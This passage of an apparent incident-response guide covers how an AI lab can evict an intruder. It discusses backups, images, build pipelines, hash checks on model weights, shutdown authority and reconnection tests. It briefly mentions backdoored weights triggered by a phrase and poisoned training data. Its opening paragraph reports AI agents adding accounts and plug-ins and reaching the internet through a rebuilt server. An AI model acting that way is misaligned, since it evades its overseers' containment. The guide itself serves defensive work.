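The formula overstates the value of a rebuild that leaves the intruder's way in open. OpenAI's first rebuild removed the accounts and plug-ins its agents had added, but the agents reached the internet through the new server within two days. The rebuild apparently did almost nothing to reduce the chance of a return, so the lab should include the cost of closing such routes in its estimate.

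### How backups, images and build pipelines restore an intruder

Suppose a lab discovers an intruder on 15 April and concludes that the intruder could have arrived as early as 3 March. It should restore programs and settings from a copy made before 3 March, even if it has an intact backup from the previous night. If it keeps only 30 days of backups, it has no such copy and will have to reinstall from the original suppliers.

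Doing the same with data would lose six weeks of work, so staff can restore recent data separately. But some files that look like data can give an intruder access. Lists of users may include the intruder's account, and lists of scheduled tasks may include the intruder's program. Some AI checkpoints use pickle, a Python file format that can run commands when a program opens it. Staff can convert those checkpoints on an isolated machine to a format that stores only numbers and their labels.

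A machine image is a standard copy used to set up many computers. If an intruder has added a malicious program to the image, reimaging 1,000 machines installs it on all of them. Many clusters are also set to restart any job that disappears, so a malicious job may return seconds after staff delete it if they haven't also changed its instructions.

Staff need the build pipeline to produce clean software, so the lab should rebuild the pipeline before using it to rebuild anything else.

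Staff can build the same program on two machines that they set up separately and compare the results. If the build process is designed to give identical files each time, a difference suggests that something is wrong with one of the machines. The comparison won't reveal malicious code in the source or in a library that both machines downloaded, so somebody still has to review the changes made since the earliest date the intruder could have got in.

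### Checking restored weights

An intruder with access to the weights could alter them as well as copy them, for example to make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Testing might never reveal that phrase, so comparing hashes is a much better check. The lab calculates a hash of each checkpoint when saving it and confirms that the file still matches before restoring it. Reading a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, so the check hardly delays recovery.

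The intruder must not be able to change the list of hashes. A lab can keep the list on storage that allows additions but no changes, or sign it with a key held offline. Signing has the advantage that any machine can check the list with the public key. If the signing key is online, the intruder may be able to get a valid signature for altered weights.

As well as the weights, the list should cover the model's instructions, its safety filters and the program that runs it, because an intruder can change the model's behaviour through any of these without altering the weights.

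Hashes have some important limits:

- They reveal changes made after the lab calculated them. If an intruder alters the training job, the altered weights go straight into the first hash.
- They can't show that the original was safe. A model trained on poisoned data will match its hash perfectly.
- They don't reveal copying, because a copied file stays the same.
- They cover the file on the disk. Malware on the machine could still change the weights after loading them into memory.

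The first limit can be expensive. Suppose an intruder may have controlled a training run for its last 12 days, and the run uses 4,000 processors at $3 an hour each. Going back to the last checkpoint from before the intrusion would discard:

4,000 × $3 × 24 × 12 = $3,456,000

The lab could repeat one day of training from the older checkpoint and compare the result with the checkpoint it saved at the time. Rounding differences usually prevent an exact match, so a small deliberate change might go unnoticed. Repeating all 12 days is safer, and probably worth the money for the lab's most important model.

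### Who can stop the lab, and who can reopen it

The law cited in CISA's *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency orders to US federal agencies in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat. CISA only encourages private companies to apply its eviction guidance, so a lab has to decide in advance who can shut down its systems.

Any responder on duty should be able to stop suspect jobs and cut off access to the weights without asking permission. If the example's 4,000 processors stand idle for two hours after a false alarm, the lab loses $24,000 of computing time. If responders instead wait two hours for an executive to answer the phone, the intruder could steal the weights. Disconnecting the whole company for several days would seriously disrupt customers, so that decision should go to a senior executive or a named deputy who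 is reachable at any hour. Staff also need a way to carry out the order when the login system is down.

Restarting a project should be harder than stopping it. Its leaders have schedules to meet, so they shouldn't be able to restart it alone. The lab could require approval from both the head of security and an executive who doesn't run the project.

Before an agency reconnects, CISA has it confirm that staff completed every task on every system, and that any machine still awaiting repair is off the network. It also asks about missing software updates and about monitoring of powerful cloud accounts. These checks mostly confirm that staff did the work. A lab should also test whether it succeeded:

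| What the lab needs to establish | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Old credentials no longer work | Staff try each one from outside the network, after the longest known revocation delay |
| Services reject the old signing key | Every service refuses a test token signed with it |
| Machines and weights match clean copies | Their hashes agree with the offline list |
| The intruder's route no longer works | Testers who did not make the repairs try that route and look for others |
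| Monitoring works | A harmless imitation of the intruder's behaviour produces an alert that reaches a person |

Staff have to set up these tests carefully. For instance, the test token must not have expired, because a service may reject an expired token and still accept a forgery that hasn't expired. An agent used as a tester needs the same restrictions as any other agent.

A quiet period is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the lab believes there is a 10% chance that the intruder is still inside, and its monitoring has a 20% chance of catching an active intruder each day. The chance of missing one for 14 days is:

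0.8^14 ≈ 4.4%

If two weeks pass without an alert, the chance that the intruder is still there falls from 10% to about 0.5%. But if the intruder is lying low and the daily chance of detection is only 2%, the chance falls only to 7.7%. CISA asked agencies to stay vigilant for a long time because the SolarWinds attackers had shown "extreme patience".

Keeping the whole lab closed until a patient intruder makes a move isn't practical. The lab can reopen in stages, starting with systems that can't reach the weights, and keep its limits on outgoing data low for some months. CISA has staff assess the remaining risk for leaders, who then decide whether to reconnect based on their confidence in the work. The assessment should also list the findings that would make the lab disconnect again, so that nobody has to debate the decision when one turns up.
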